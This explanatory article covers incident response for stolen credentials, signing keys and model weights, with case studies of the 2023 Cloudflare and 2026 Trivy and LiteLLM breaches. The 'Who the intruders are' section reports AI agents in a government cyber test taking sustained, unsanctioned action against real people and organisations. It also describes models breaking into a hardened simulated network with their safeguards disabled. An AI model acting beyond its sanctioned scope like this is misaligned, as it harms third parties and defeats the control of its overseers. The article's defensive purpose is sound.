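# Securing model weights, signing keys and API credentials after an intruder has settled in

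## What can be replaced after a theft, and what cannot

A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove that it may use a system, such as a password, key or token. An organisation that finds an intruder in its network usually replaces the credentials the intruder may have seen. Replacement is a complete remedy for some stolen things but achieves little or nothing for others, and AI companies own many of both kinds.

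Suppose an engineer at an AI lab finds one of the lab's API keys in a public code repository. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request so that a service accepts the request and bills the right customer. The service checks the key against a list of valid keys every time. The lab obtains a new key, gives it to the programs that need it, and has the service remove the old one from the list, so the thief's next request fails. If the thief had nothing else, this ends the incident, although the thief keeps any data already fetched and the lab still pays for the computing time already used.

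An intruder who has spent days inside the lab's network may also have reached tokens, signing keys and model weights. A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a system issues after login and that works for anyone who holds it. A signing key is a secret used to mark tokens, software or files as genuine, so anyone who holds it can make forgeries that pass the check. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a copy is enough to run it.

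| Asset | What a thief can do with it | What undoes the theft |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense | Revocation: the service strikes the key off its list |
| Self-contained signed token | Act as the user or program that the token names | Often only the token's expiry |
| Signing key | Make new tokens or software releases that pass as genuine | A new key, and an end to trust in the old one wherever anything checks its signatures |
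| Model weights | Run, study or alter the model on any suitable hardware | Nothing: the owner cannot recall a copy |

Weights are the extreme case because a thief can use them without anyone's permission. An API key is useful only while a service accepts it, but stolen weights can run on the thief's own machine, where the lab has no way to refuse requests. Changing every password doesn't affect the copy, and training a better model only makes it less valuable over time. The most useful defences act before the thief finishes copying the weights. One is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a network in a given time.

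### How a service checks a signed token

The harm from a stolen token or signing key depends on how services check it. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes two designs. In one, a central server keeps a record of every login session, and applications check with it that a session is still valid. This design is generally considered more secure because an administrator can cancel a session at any moment. In the other, the token contains all the information the application needs, so the application doesn't have to contact a server. Large services tend to prefer self-contained tokens because a central server handles heavy traffic poorly and rarely works across separate organisations.

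*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines a common token format. Each token is a string that the issuer can sign, and it contains a set of claims, or pieces of information about someone or something.

1. A user or program proves its identity to the issuer, the system in charge of logins.
2. The issuer writes the claims: who the holder is, which service the token is for, when the issuer made it and when it expires.
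3. The issuer computes a signature from the claims and its private signing key, and attaches it together with a label that identifies the key.
4. The holder sends the token to the service.
5. The service takes the matching public key, which the issuer publishes for anyone to fetch, and uses it to check the signature. It then checks that the token is meant for this service and has not expired.

For claims *m*, the issuer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and the service accepts the signature if Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) is true. Changing a single character of *m* makes the check fail. Knowing the public key does not help anyone produce a valid *s*, so the issuer can share that key freely.

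Once a service has the public key, it can check any number of tokens without contacting the issuer, so a stolen token can keep working after the user's account is disabled. Suppose the issuer makes a token at 14:00 that lasts one hour, an intruder copies it at 14:05, and the lab disables the user's account at 14:10. The issuer will make no more tokens for that user, but the copy may keep working until 15:00. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe cutting off all of a user's outstanding access tokens as extremely complicated, "if not technically impossible". They mainly recommend short lifetimes, generally no more than an hour.

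Many systems issue a refresh token so that people don't have to log in again every hour. This is a longer-lived credential that the holder exchanges with the issuer for new short-lived tokens. If the issuer cancels the refresh token and refuses further exchanges, a thief can use only the short-lived tokens already obtained, and only until they expire.

Theft of the private signing key is much worse. The thief can carry out steps 2 and 3 alone and impersonate any user, as intruders did in 2023 with a key stolen from Microsoft. The signature is mathematically correct. The issuer has no record of a login because none took place, so an investigator who searches its records for misuse finds nothing. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo says that a compromised signing key makes it "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with attacks.

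To recover from the theft of a signing key, the issuer makes a new key pair and removes the old public key from the list it publishes. Every service that stored a copy of the old public key must then delete that copy, or the service will keep accepting forged tokens. The change also invalidates genuine tokens signed with the old key, so people and programs across the organisation have to log in again. This disruption gives a company that only suspects a theft some reason to hesitate.

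A lab can make the private key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs or decrypts on request without releasing the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require one for the most sensitive federal systems. An intruder who controls a machine with permission to use the module cannot take the key and sign with it elsewhere, but can request signatures for as long as that control lasts. These forgeries remain valid until they expire or the lab retires the key.

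The same guide recommends using each signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for many customers, three months if it serves only one customer, and a year if it is for a system on an organisation's own premises. If services actually stop accepting the old key when it is replaced, a stolen key will stop working even if nobody notices the theft.

### Replacing credentials and removing intruders

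Rotation means issuing a new credential to replace an old one, and revocation means making the old one stop working. People often say "rotate" for both, but a system can easily do one without the other, and routine maintenance does this on purpose. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise issuers to let old and new signing keys overlap for a while so that nothing breaks during the changeover. After a theft, that overlap gives the thief more time to use the stolen key.

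Neither step removes an intruder from the network. Containment stops the intruder from reaching further systems or sending data out. It can be quick, but it may leave the intruder on the machines already taken. Eviction removes every way the intruder can get back in, so it depends on the organisation knowing what those ways are. A rebuild recreates a system from sources known to be clean instead of repairing it in place. Defenders then no longer need to find every alteration on the old machine, but they do need to be sure the sources are clean, because a backup made after the intruder arrived may contain whatever the intruder left behind.

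Intruders are hard to evict because of persistence, the ability to keep or regain access after a restart, a password change or a partial cleanup. *Persistence*, an entry in a catalogue of attack and defence techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, defines the term to include access that survives "changed credentials". Common methods include adding an account, or giving an existing one extra permissions, and later logging in like any employee. Enrolling a phone or laptop as someone's trusted device can have the same effect, since the enrolment may outlast that person's password. A malicious plug-in loads whenever its host program starts. An intruder who alters the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases software, can add their code to each new release, including the one defenders install as part of their cleanup. An intruder who has kept a copy of a signing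 key can make new tokens without leaving anything on the victim's machines.

### Four ways replacement fails

An organisation can replace a large number of credentials and still have its intruder, for any of four reasons.

1. The organisation misses a credential. Service accounts, which programs use rather than people, are a likely place for this, because no employee types the password or remembers that it exists.
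2. The intruder reads the new credential. Replacements usually pass through a secrets store, the service in which an organisation keeps the credentials its programs use, and often through the build pipeline as well. Someone who can still read either one collects the new credential along with its rightful users.
3. The intruder can forge credentials. New passwords do not matter to someone who can sign a token saying that the login has already happened.
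4. The intruder's access never depended on the replaced credential. It may run through a plug-in or an unrepaired software flaw. In the case of copied weights, the thief no longer needs access at all.

One intrusion can give attackers several means of access. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in December 2020, attackers compromised thousands of organisations through malware in a supplier's product. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount that the attackers then exposed signing certificates and forged login statements, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password). Resetting every employee's password would have left both the malware and the forgeries working.

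To avoid missing any credentials when it replaces them, an organisation needs an inventory made before the incident. The NIST draft asks organisations to record each key's purpose, location and expected lifetime. If the intruder can read the secrets store, the organisation has to cut off that access before storing new credentials there, or it will have to replace them again. It also has to revoke any stolen signing key before anyone can rely on the new passwords.

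### Who the intruders are

States break in to spy, as in the SolarWinds case, and would have obvious uses for a rival's model weights. Criminals look for things they can sell, hold to ransom or use at someone else's expense, which at an AI company includes computing power. Replacing credentials does not shut out insiders unless the organisation also withdraws their permission, because employees and contractors receive the new credentials through the normal channels.

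The list now also includes AI agents, models that pursue a task over many steps by operating software themselves. Human attackers use some of them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cites a report from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attackers exploited old weaknesses, but could try them faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Other agents have acted with no attacker behind them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

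The same institute has tested what an agent can do in a well-defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives results for its hardest simulated company network, which has no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows environments for corporate systems, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on its machines. The models started without login credentials. They had to take administrative control of the research systems using the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, and nobody told them how to get it.

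Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not observed this behavior on its earlier simulated networks.

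The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The router flaw makes the test a poor measure of how well a model breaks in from outside, but this matters less here because the intruder is already inside. The missing security team is a more serious gap for anyone planning a cleanup. Because nobody tried to remove the models, the runs provide no evidence on whether an agent could keep its access while defenders tried to remove it.

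The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wants the findings read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, is more guarded. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he told organisations not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened network today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

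Even on the cautious reading, these times and costs are a reason to clean up quickly. If defenders take a week to replace their credentials, an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra has time for about ten attempts of median length, at a total cost of less than $2,000. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open-weight models of comparable skill to appear during 2027. Anyone could then download one and run it privately, and its developer would be unable to cut off an attacker by suspending an account or revoking a key.

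## Cloudflare, 2023: four credentials left unchanged

Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. In November 2023 an intruder entered its internal systems using credentials stolen a month earlier in a breach of Okta, the company that handles its employees' logins. Cloudflare had meant to replace every credential exposed in that breach, but it missed four out of thousands.

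### The breach at Okta

Okta's customers sometimes send its support staff a file that records their browser's traffic, to help diagnose a fault. The file may contain the token for the customer's login session. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an attacker had access to such files from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The attacker reached files belonging to 134 customers and took over login sessions at five of them.

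For 14 days Okta's investigators overlooked the attacker's downloads because they were checking the logs for files opened from within a support case. The attacker had used a separate Files tab, which produces a different kind of log entry. On 17 October Okta disabled the service account the attacker was using and revoked the tokens in the files it knew about. A day later it found that the logs lacked the attacker's final hours of access, and on 19 October it revoked more tokens, from newly discovered files.

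On 18 October, between those two rounds, Cloudflare discovered that someone had used a token from one of its own support tickets to enter its Okta system with administrator rights. Its security team responded more than a day before Okta warned the company. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the team had identified the "complete scope of compromise" and acted before the attackers could establish persistence.

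### Why Cloudflare left four credentials in place

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's post-mortem of the later intrusion (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, February 2024), lists one service token and three service accounts that the company had failed to rotate. Most of them gave access to Atlassian software: Jira (bug and task tracking), Confluence (a wiki) and Bitbucket (source code storage).

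| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to the Atlassian system |
| Service account for Smartsheet, an outside application | Administrator's rights in Jira |
| Service account for Bitbucket | Source code |
| Service account for an Amazon cloud environment | Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no customer data and no route to the global network |

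Cloudflare left these four credentials unchanged because it wrongly believed they were unused. Prince and colleagues don't explain where that belief came from. The trade publication TechTarget asked the company for further comment but had received no reply by publication. Perhaps nobody noticed that programs were still using the credentials.

Even if the four credentials had been unused, as Cloudflare believed, that was a poor reason to leave them working, because a service accepts a valid credential no matter how long it has gone unused. Deleting four unused credentials would have caused almost no disruption. These were in fact in use, so deleting them would probably have broken something, and Cloudflare would have learned of its mistake from the complaints.

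### From the first login attempt to the last

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the October attack. Rechecking the list during those four weeks could have prevented the whole intrusion. The intruder failed to get into Okta or Cloudflare's customer dashboard. The Amazon account worked but gave no useful access. On 15 November the intruder used two of the others together, the Moveworks token to pass the gateway in front of the Atlassian system and the Smartsheet account to log in behind it. Replacing either one would have blocked this route.

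Cloudflare employees use Jira, a ticket tracker, and Confluence, a wiki, to write about how the company's systems work. The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million Jira tickets. Some of the tickets covered secret rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so the intruder could read about the cleanup that had left their access in place.

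On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and added it to several groups. The new account would preserve access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November the intruder used a Jira plug-in to install Sliver, a program that both security testers and attackers use to control machines remotely.

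The intruder used the Atlassian server to try to reach a console server in a São Paulo data centre that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. The attempt was possible because Cloudflare had failed to enforce an access rule, but it did not succeed. Over the next day the intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not establish whether these copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen.

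The alert that exposed the intruder came on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day in the United States.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 15:58 | The intruder adds the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group |
| 16:00 | An automated alert about the change reaches the security team |
| 16:35 | The team deactivates the Smartsheet account |
| 17:23 | The team finds and deactivates the account the intruder created |
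| 21:31 | New firewall rules block the intruder's known internet addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | The team removes Sliver |

The team quickly deactivated the Smartsheet account, but by then the intruder no longer needed it. The invented employee's separate login worked for another 48 minutes. Both accounts were disabled by 17:23, but Sliver kept running because it was on the server itself and took instructions from a machine outside Cloudflare. The last known activity came 18 hours after the first deactivation and 13 hours after the firewall rules, which covered only the addresses the team had identified.

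### Replacing everything

Cloudflare brought in the security firm CrowdStrike on 26 November to investigate independently. The next day, Cloudflare assigned much of its technical staff to a project called Code Red, which ran until 5 January. The staff rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. They also physically separated test systems from the rest.

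The staff then reimaged and restarted every machine in the global network, along with all the Atlassian products. Reimaging a machine means wiping it and reinstalling its software from a standard copy. Cloudflare had some grounds for trusting that copy, since its logs showed that the intruder had tried and failed to reach the systems that build and release its software. Few organisations rebuild this much. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, chose a partial rebuild after its intrusion in July 2026.

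The São Paulo equipment went back to its manufacturers, whose investigators found no trace of an intruder. Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

Staff also looked for credentials pasted into Jira tickets or left in source code. They deleted every browser recording from the wiki in case any held a token, because the Okta breach had started with similar recordings.

### What the response bought

CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and it agreed that the last sign of the intruder dated from 24 November, three days before Code Red began. As far as anyone knows, then, the intruder was already out when Cloudflare rotated the 5,000 credentials, and none of the machines it reimaged in the global network had been compromised.

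The argument for rotating everything anyway is that Cloudflare could not rely much on its own judgement at the time. It conceded in a quarterly filing of May 2024 that it had believed it had "fully contained" the October breach, which then contributed to the November one. A narrower cleanup would have required the same kind of judgement about which credentials and machines were safe, and rotating everything made most of those judgements unnecessary.

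The intruder had also learned things that Cloudflare could not take back. Almost all of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, remote access, employee identity or running the global network. Prince and colleagues believe a state was behind the attack and wanted lasting access to that network, so they had reason to expect another attempt. New credentials and clean machines made the stolen knowledge less useful for getting back in. The company worried less about losing the code itself, much of which it already publishes. An AI lab that found copies of its model weights on a compromised server would have more reason to worry about the loss itself.

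Code Red mostly took up people's time, and it was the company's highest priority for over a month. In Cloudflare's *Teamwork for Internet security* (2024), Ranee Bray, the chief of staff of its security team, says that finance, communications and human resources had to help the engineers. She calls the work "truly proactive" and says the 30-day deadline helped people keep going because they could see an end to it. Cloudflare's *Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2024) gives a headcount of 3,682. A month of work by even a few hundred of those employees would be a serious expense, but it doesn't show up in the results. Adjusted operating profit for the quarter was $39.8 million, up from $16.8 million a year earlier, and the May filing reports no material effect on the business. Most of the staff would have been paid anyway, so the main loss was probably the work they put aside.

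Mass rotation can break any program that doesn't receive its new credential. An intruder who is still present may also read the new credentials during the replacement, as happened in 2026 at Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Cloudflare reduced the second risk by removing Sliver before Code Red began.

The credential rotation seems the easiest part to defend, because incomplete rotation had caused the intrusion. Reimaging the whole network is harder to defend but still reasonable for a company whose machines handle so much of other people's traffic. Replacing hardware that the intruder never entered, after its makers had found nothing wrong, is much harder to justify on the evidence. The replacement was presumably less disruptive than it sounds, since the data centre had not opened.

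### The inventory problem

An organisation can rotate only the credentials it knows exist. Suppose a company has 5,000 credentials and replaces 99.9% of them after a breach:

5,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 5

Replacing 99.9% of 5,000 leaked credentials leaves five that still work. Cloudflare's figures may have been similar. It has disclosed only that "thousands" leaked from Okta, but if there were 5,000, it replaced 99.92% of them and missed four.

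A complete rotation can be unlikely even when the error rate is low. If each of 5,000 credentials has a 0.1% chance of being overlooked, independently of the others, the chance of overlooking none is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. For a 95% chance of missing none, the company would have to cut its error rate to about one in 100,000.

Mistakes are rarely independent, though. At Cloudflare, one wrong belief led to all four, so checking that belief could have caught them all. The percentage also gives every credential equal weight, although the Smartsheet account gave the intruder control of Jira and the Amazon account gave them almost nothing. A company that can't check every credential twice should start with those with administrator rights.

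Cloudflare seems to have known that its four credentials existed, but many organisations have credentials that appear on no list because someone typed them into a script to make it work. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warned after a suspected breach at Oracle that such embedded credentials are difficult to discover and can give an intruder long-term access. Searching source code will not find them all. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes about 28% of leaks to collaboration and productivity tools outside code repositories.

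Owners can be slow to act even when a credential is public. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of working credentials exposed on public websites, found that they stayed there for 12 months on average and that only 10% disappeared in the first month. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, rechecked some that it had found in public code in 2022 and reports that 64% still worked four years later. It blames fear of outages, since a team that doesn't know which programs depend on a credential can't tell what will break when it changes.

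Bray's main lesson from Code Red was to automate such work before an incident, because manual processes are too slow during one. Cloudflare's response to its next supplier breach suggests another remedy. In August 2025 an attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases using credentials stolen from Salesloft, a supplier whose chatbot connected to Cloudflare's customer support records. Cloudflare (2025) says that it disconnected every outside service from those records, not just the chatbot, and then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now rotates weekly. Under this procedure, a connection that staff forget stays off until somebody notices it is missing, whereas the connections they overlooked in 2023 stayed on.

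The company also searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. A list of the tokens it had issued would not have shown that old support cases contained copies.

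## Trivy, 2026: new credentials exposed during rotation

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Aqua Security maintains it as an open-source project and also sells a commercial product that contains a version of it. In late February 2026, attackers stole credentials from the open-source project. The maintainers replaced them, but on 19 March the attackers published malicious versions of the scanner. They may have read the new credentials while the maintainers were still retiring the old ones, whereas Cloudflare's cleanup failed because it did not replace four credentials.

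### Why a build pipeline holds so many secrets

Developers usually run Trivy inside a build pipeline, where it scans each new version of their software before release. On GitHub, a site for storing and building code, a pipeline consists of workflows, or lists of automated steps. A step can be a ready-made component that somebody else maintains. Trivy's is called trivy-action, and *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 workflows refer to it.

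The pipeline needs a credential for nearly every system it touches. It may download private source code, test the software against a database, upload the finished package to a public index and install it on cloud servers. A scanner needs few of these credentials, but the steps often share one machine, so a malicious scanner can read the credentials the other steps use. Attackers hid malware in Trivy, and Microsoft (2026) observed it searching such machines for database logins, private network settings and keys to three big cloud services. The malware also tried to copy every secret in any cluster it could reach.

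### From February to 22 March

The first theft was on 27 February, when attackers exploited a badly configured workflow that the security firm BoostSecurity had spotted the previous November. They copied secrets from the memory of the machine running it, including a privileged token for aqua-bot, a service account that did routine jobs for the project. Proulx found that at least 33 workflows used this token.

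The maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated credentials. Ordinary work resumed, and they released version 0.69.3 two days later.

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and began replacing older versions of trivy-action. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) puts containment at about 20:38 that evening, when the team removed malicious files from its distribution channels. But the attackers still had access. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026), a timeline of the attack, records aqua-bot adding credential-stealing workflows to three projects between 21:31 and 21:36. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that at 03:26 the next morning the attackers again pointed the "latest" version of Trivy on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, at malicious content.

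They also interfered with the response by using aqua-bot to delete the online discussion where users were following the February theft. When a replacement discussion opened, dozens of fake accounts flooded it with meaningless praise.

On 22 March the attackers uploaded two more malicious versions to Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Trivy's maintainers say in their security advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), that the uploads used separately compromised Docker Hub credentials. The malicious release process of 19 March could access a Docker Hub token, so the second attack may have exposed the credentials used in the third, although the maintainers have not confirmed this. The same process could also access a key that the project had used since 2019 to sign Linux packages. Proulx noted on 20 March that nobody had replaced the key.

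Aqua brought in the incident response firm Sygnia. A Trivy maintainer later announced that a full reset had invalidated all earlier credentials, and apologised that the response had been less effective than it should have been (itaysk, 2026, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*).

### Two explanations for the attackers' return

The maintainers' advisory says the March rotation was not "atomic", meaning that they did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. The process took a few days, during which the advisory says the attackers "could have" used a token that still worked to copy newly issued secrets. The maintainers don't claim to have found evidence that the attackers did this.

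Aqua Security's own timeline has a simpler explanation, which is that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid. If so, they may never have needed a new credential. Cloudflare's intruder did not need one either.

The two accounts of the incident are compatible, since an intruder can use a credential that someone forgot to revoke to read the replacements. They still call for different remedies. A complete inventory would catch a forgotten credential, but it would not stop an intruder from reading new ones during the rotation.

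Some evidence supports the maintainers' version. Proulx at first wrote that nobody had rotated the aqua-bot token, then corrected this after another researcher examined the records of a scheduled job that used the token. The job failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again on 1 March, as it would if somebody had revoked the old token and later supplied a new one. But the attackers controlled aqua-bot on 19 March. They could have read its new token, or they could have entered some other way and taken over the account during the attack.

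Knowing how many credentials the rotation missed might help settle the question, but Aqua has not published the number, as Robert (2026), an independent critic of its response, points out. Robert also argues that a botched rotation is worse than none, because users spent 18 days believing the incident was over. That overstates the harm, since every stolen credential would have kept working without a rotation. But the false reassurance probably did discourage users from taking their own precautions.

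### The race between old and new credentials

The danger the maintainers describe depends on the order of two events. Suppose an intruder has copied an old credential, A, that can read the secrets store. The staff plan to replace A with a new credential, B, that has the same permissions, and to keep B in the same store.

| Time | If staff issue B first | If staff revoke A first |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Staff put B in the store | Staff revoke A |
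| 09:05 | The intruder uses A to read B | The intruder tries A and fails |
| 12:00 | Staff revoke A | Staff put B in the store |
| 12:05 | The intruder logs in with B | The intruder has no working credential |

The intruder can read B from the time it enters the store until A stops working, which is three hours here. Shortening this gap has limited benefit, because a script that checks the store every minute needs only one minute to find B. Revoking A first removes the gap, but programs that depend on A cannot run until B arrives. The aqua-bot job apparently had such an outage, lasting up to 36 hours.

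Revoking first is not enough if the intruder has a second stolen credential, C, that can also read the store. Suppose the staff replace the two in turn:

1. They revoke A and store B. The intruder reads B with C.
2. They revoke C and store its replacement, D. The intruder reads D with B.

The staff revoked each old credential before issuing its replacement, but the intruder still got both new ones. This could have happened to the aqua-bot token if the attackers had another credential that could read the store. To prevent it, the staff need to revoke both A and C before they store either B or D. In general, staff need to revoke every stolen credential that can read the store before they store the first replacement. The revocations can happen at different times, as long as no new secret enters the store between them.

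Staff need to revoke stolen credentials simultaneously when those credentials can create new ones. If they revoke A at 09:00 and C at 09:10, the intruder may notice that A has failed and use C to create a credential that isn't on the staff's list. Staff can prevent this by revoking A and C together, or by first disabling the ability to create credentials. They also have to search the records for anything the intruder created earlier.

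Docker recommends revoking all credentials at once, before issuing any replacements. This is the safest general rule because nobody can be sure during an incident which credentials can read or create others. Self-contained tokens complicate it, because staff must let them expire, or block them some other way, before storing any new credentials.

An organisation that cannot tolerate an outage could build a second secrets store that none of the old credentials can open. It would put the new credentials there, switch its programs to the new store and then revoke the old credentials. The intruder could not use the copies of A and C to read the new store, but every machine that collects a credential from it would have to be clean.

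### 76 of 77 versions

GitHub projects label their versions with tags, and workflows usually specify a component by its tag. Anyone with permission to change the project can point an existing tag at different code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action and all seven on setup-trivy, a component that installs the scanner. Workflows that used those tags fetched malware the next time they ran, even if they had specified the same version for years.

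GitHub's advisory gives the periods of exposure, in UTC:

| Component | Malicious from | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |

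Docker is more cautious about its own library, warning everyone who downloaded the "latest" version during the 79 hours between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

The malware ran before the real scan, sent off what it found and then let the scan finish, so users saw the results they expected. Workflows that specified the exact code by commit hash, instead of by tag, were mostly safe. However, older versions of trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by tag, so a user who had pinned one of those versions by hash got the genuine trivy-action but could still get a malicious setup-trivy.

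Anyone who had run a malicious version had to assume that the attackers held every secret it could reach. One victim was the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to steal a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March. They used that key to create a second one and attached it to an existing user, so revoking only the first would have left them with access. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, and staff disabled both keys the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

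### LiteLLM and the AI industry

The malware carried a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025. Aqua Security says the label could be meant to mislead but considers it plausible because the tools resemble the group's earlier ones. Over the following days, the same campaign spread to other developer tools, including LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call AI models from many companies in the same way. Such a package often has access to an API key for each of those companies.

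On 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. That is an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would have been of a specific older version.

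LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to the Trivy scan in their own pipeline, while describing this as their present understanding. They name three weaknesses:

- All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
- The credentials for publishing releases were long-lived and sat in that environment.
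- The pipeline did not ask for a fixed version of Trivy.

The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded the packages directly on 24 March. Aqua had published guidance for affected users on 20 March, but it had no list of Trivy's users and could not warn them individually. If LiteLLM had replaced its publishing credentials between the malicious scan and 24 March, the stolen ones would have been useless.

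The victims included at least one supplier to the big AI labs, Mercor. It recruits experts to help train AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company says it was one of thousands of firms affected. It has not confirmed reports that the breach exposed its customers' data.

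SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines may have been exposed. CloudSEK reconstructed possible exposure, not actual break-ins, and says the figures need independent verification.

### Separate build systems

Aqua has repeatedly reported no sign that the attack affected its commercial product. It builds that product outside GitHub, and the product shares no code repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project. The credentials stolen from the open-source project would therefore not have given access to the commercial product.

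Aqua's commercial version also lags behind the open-source Trivy releases, and staff review new code for security before adding it. The maintainers withdrew version 0.69.4 after about three hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept it out of the commercial version, whether or not the reviewers would have recognised the malware.

Robert fairly objects that any security vendor would offer this reassurance after an attack on its free product, and that Aqua has published no outside audit of the separation. The design Aqua describes would block both known routes, but customers have only the company's word that it works as described. On 22 March the attackers went beyond the public Trivy code and reached some internal Aqua repositories.

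Other distributors avoided the malware in a similar way. Homebrew, which supplies software mainly to Mac users, compiled version 0.69.4 from Trivy's public source code. The attackers inserted their code only when Trivy's own pipeline built the release, so Homebrew's copies were clean. Docker also builds a hardened edition of Trivy from source, and stopped updates to that edition after learning of the attack.

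LiteLLM adopted some of the same protections. It deleted or replaced the affected keys, paused releases and built a new pipeline that runs tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to use short-lived publishing credentials and to wait before installing new versions of third-party software. LiteLLM released its first version from the new pipeline on 30 March.

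In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole cloud credentials and keys to AI services. The malware also reached users of the Docker version, whereas the March attack had not affected the official Docker version. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages. Separate environments limit what a malicious scanner can steal, but they do little to stop someone whose tokens let them approve a release.

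### Isolating machines before revoking credentials

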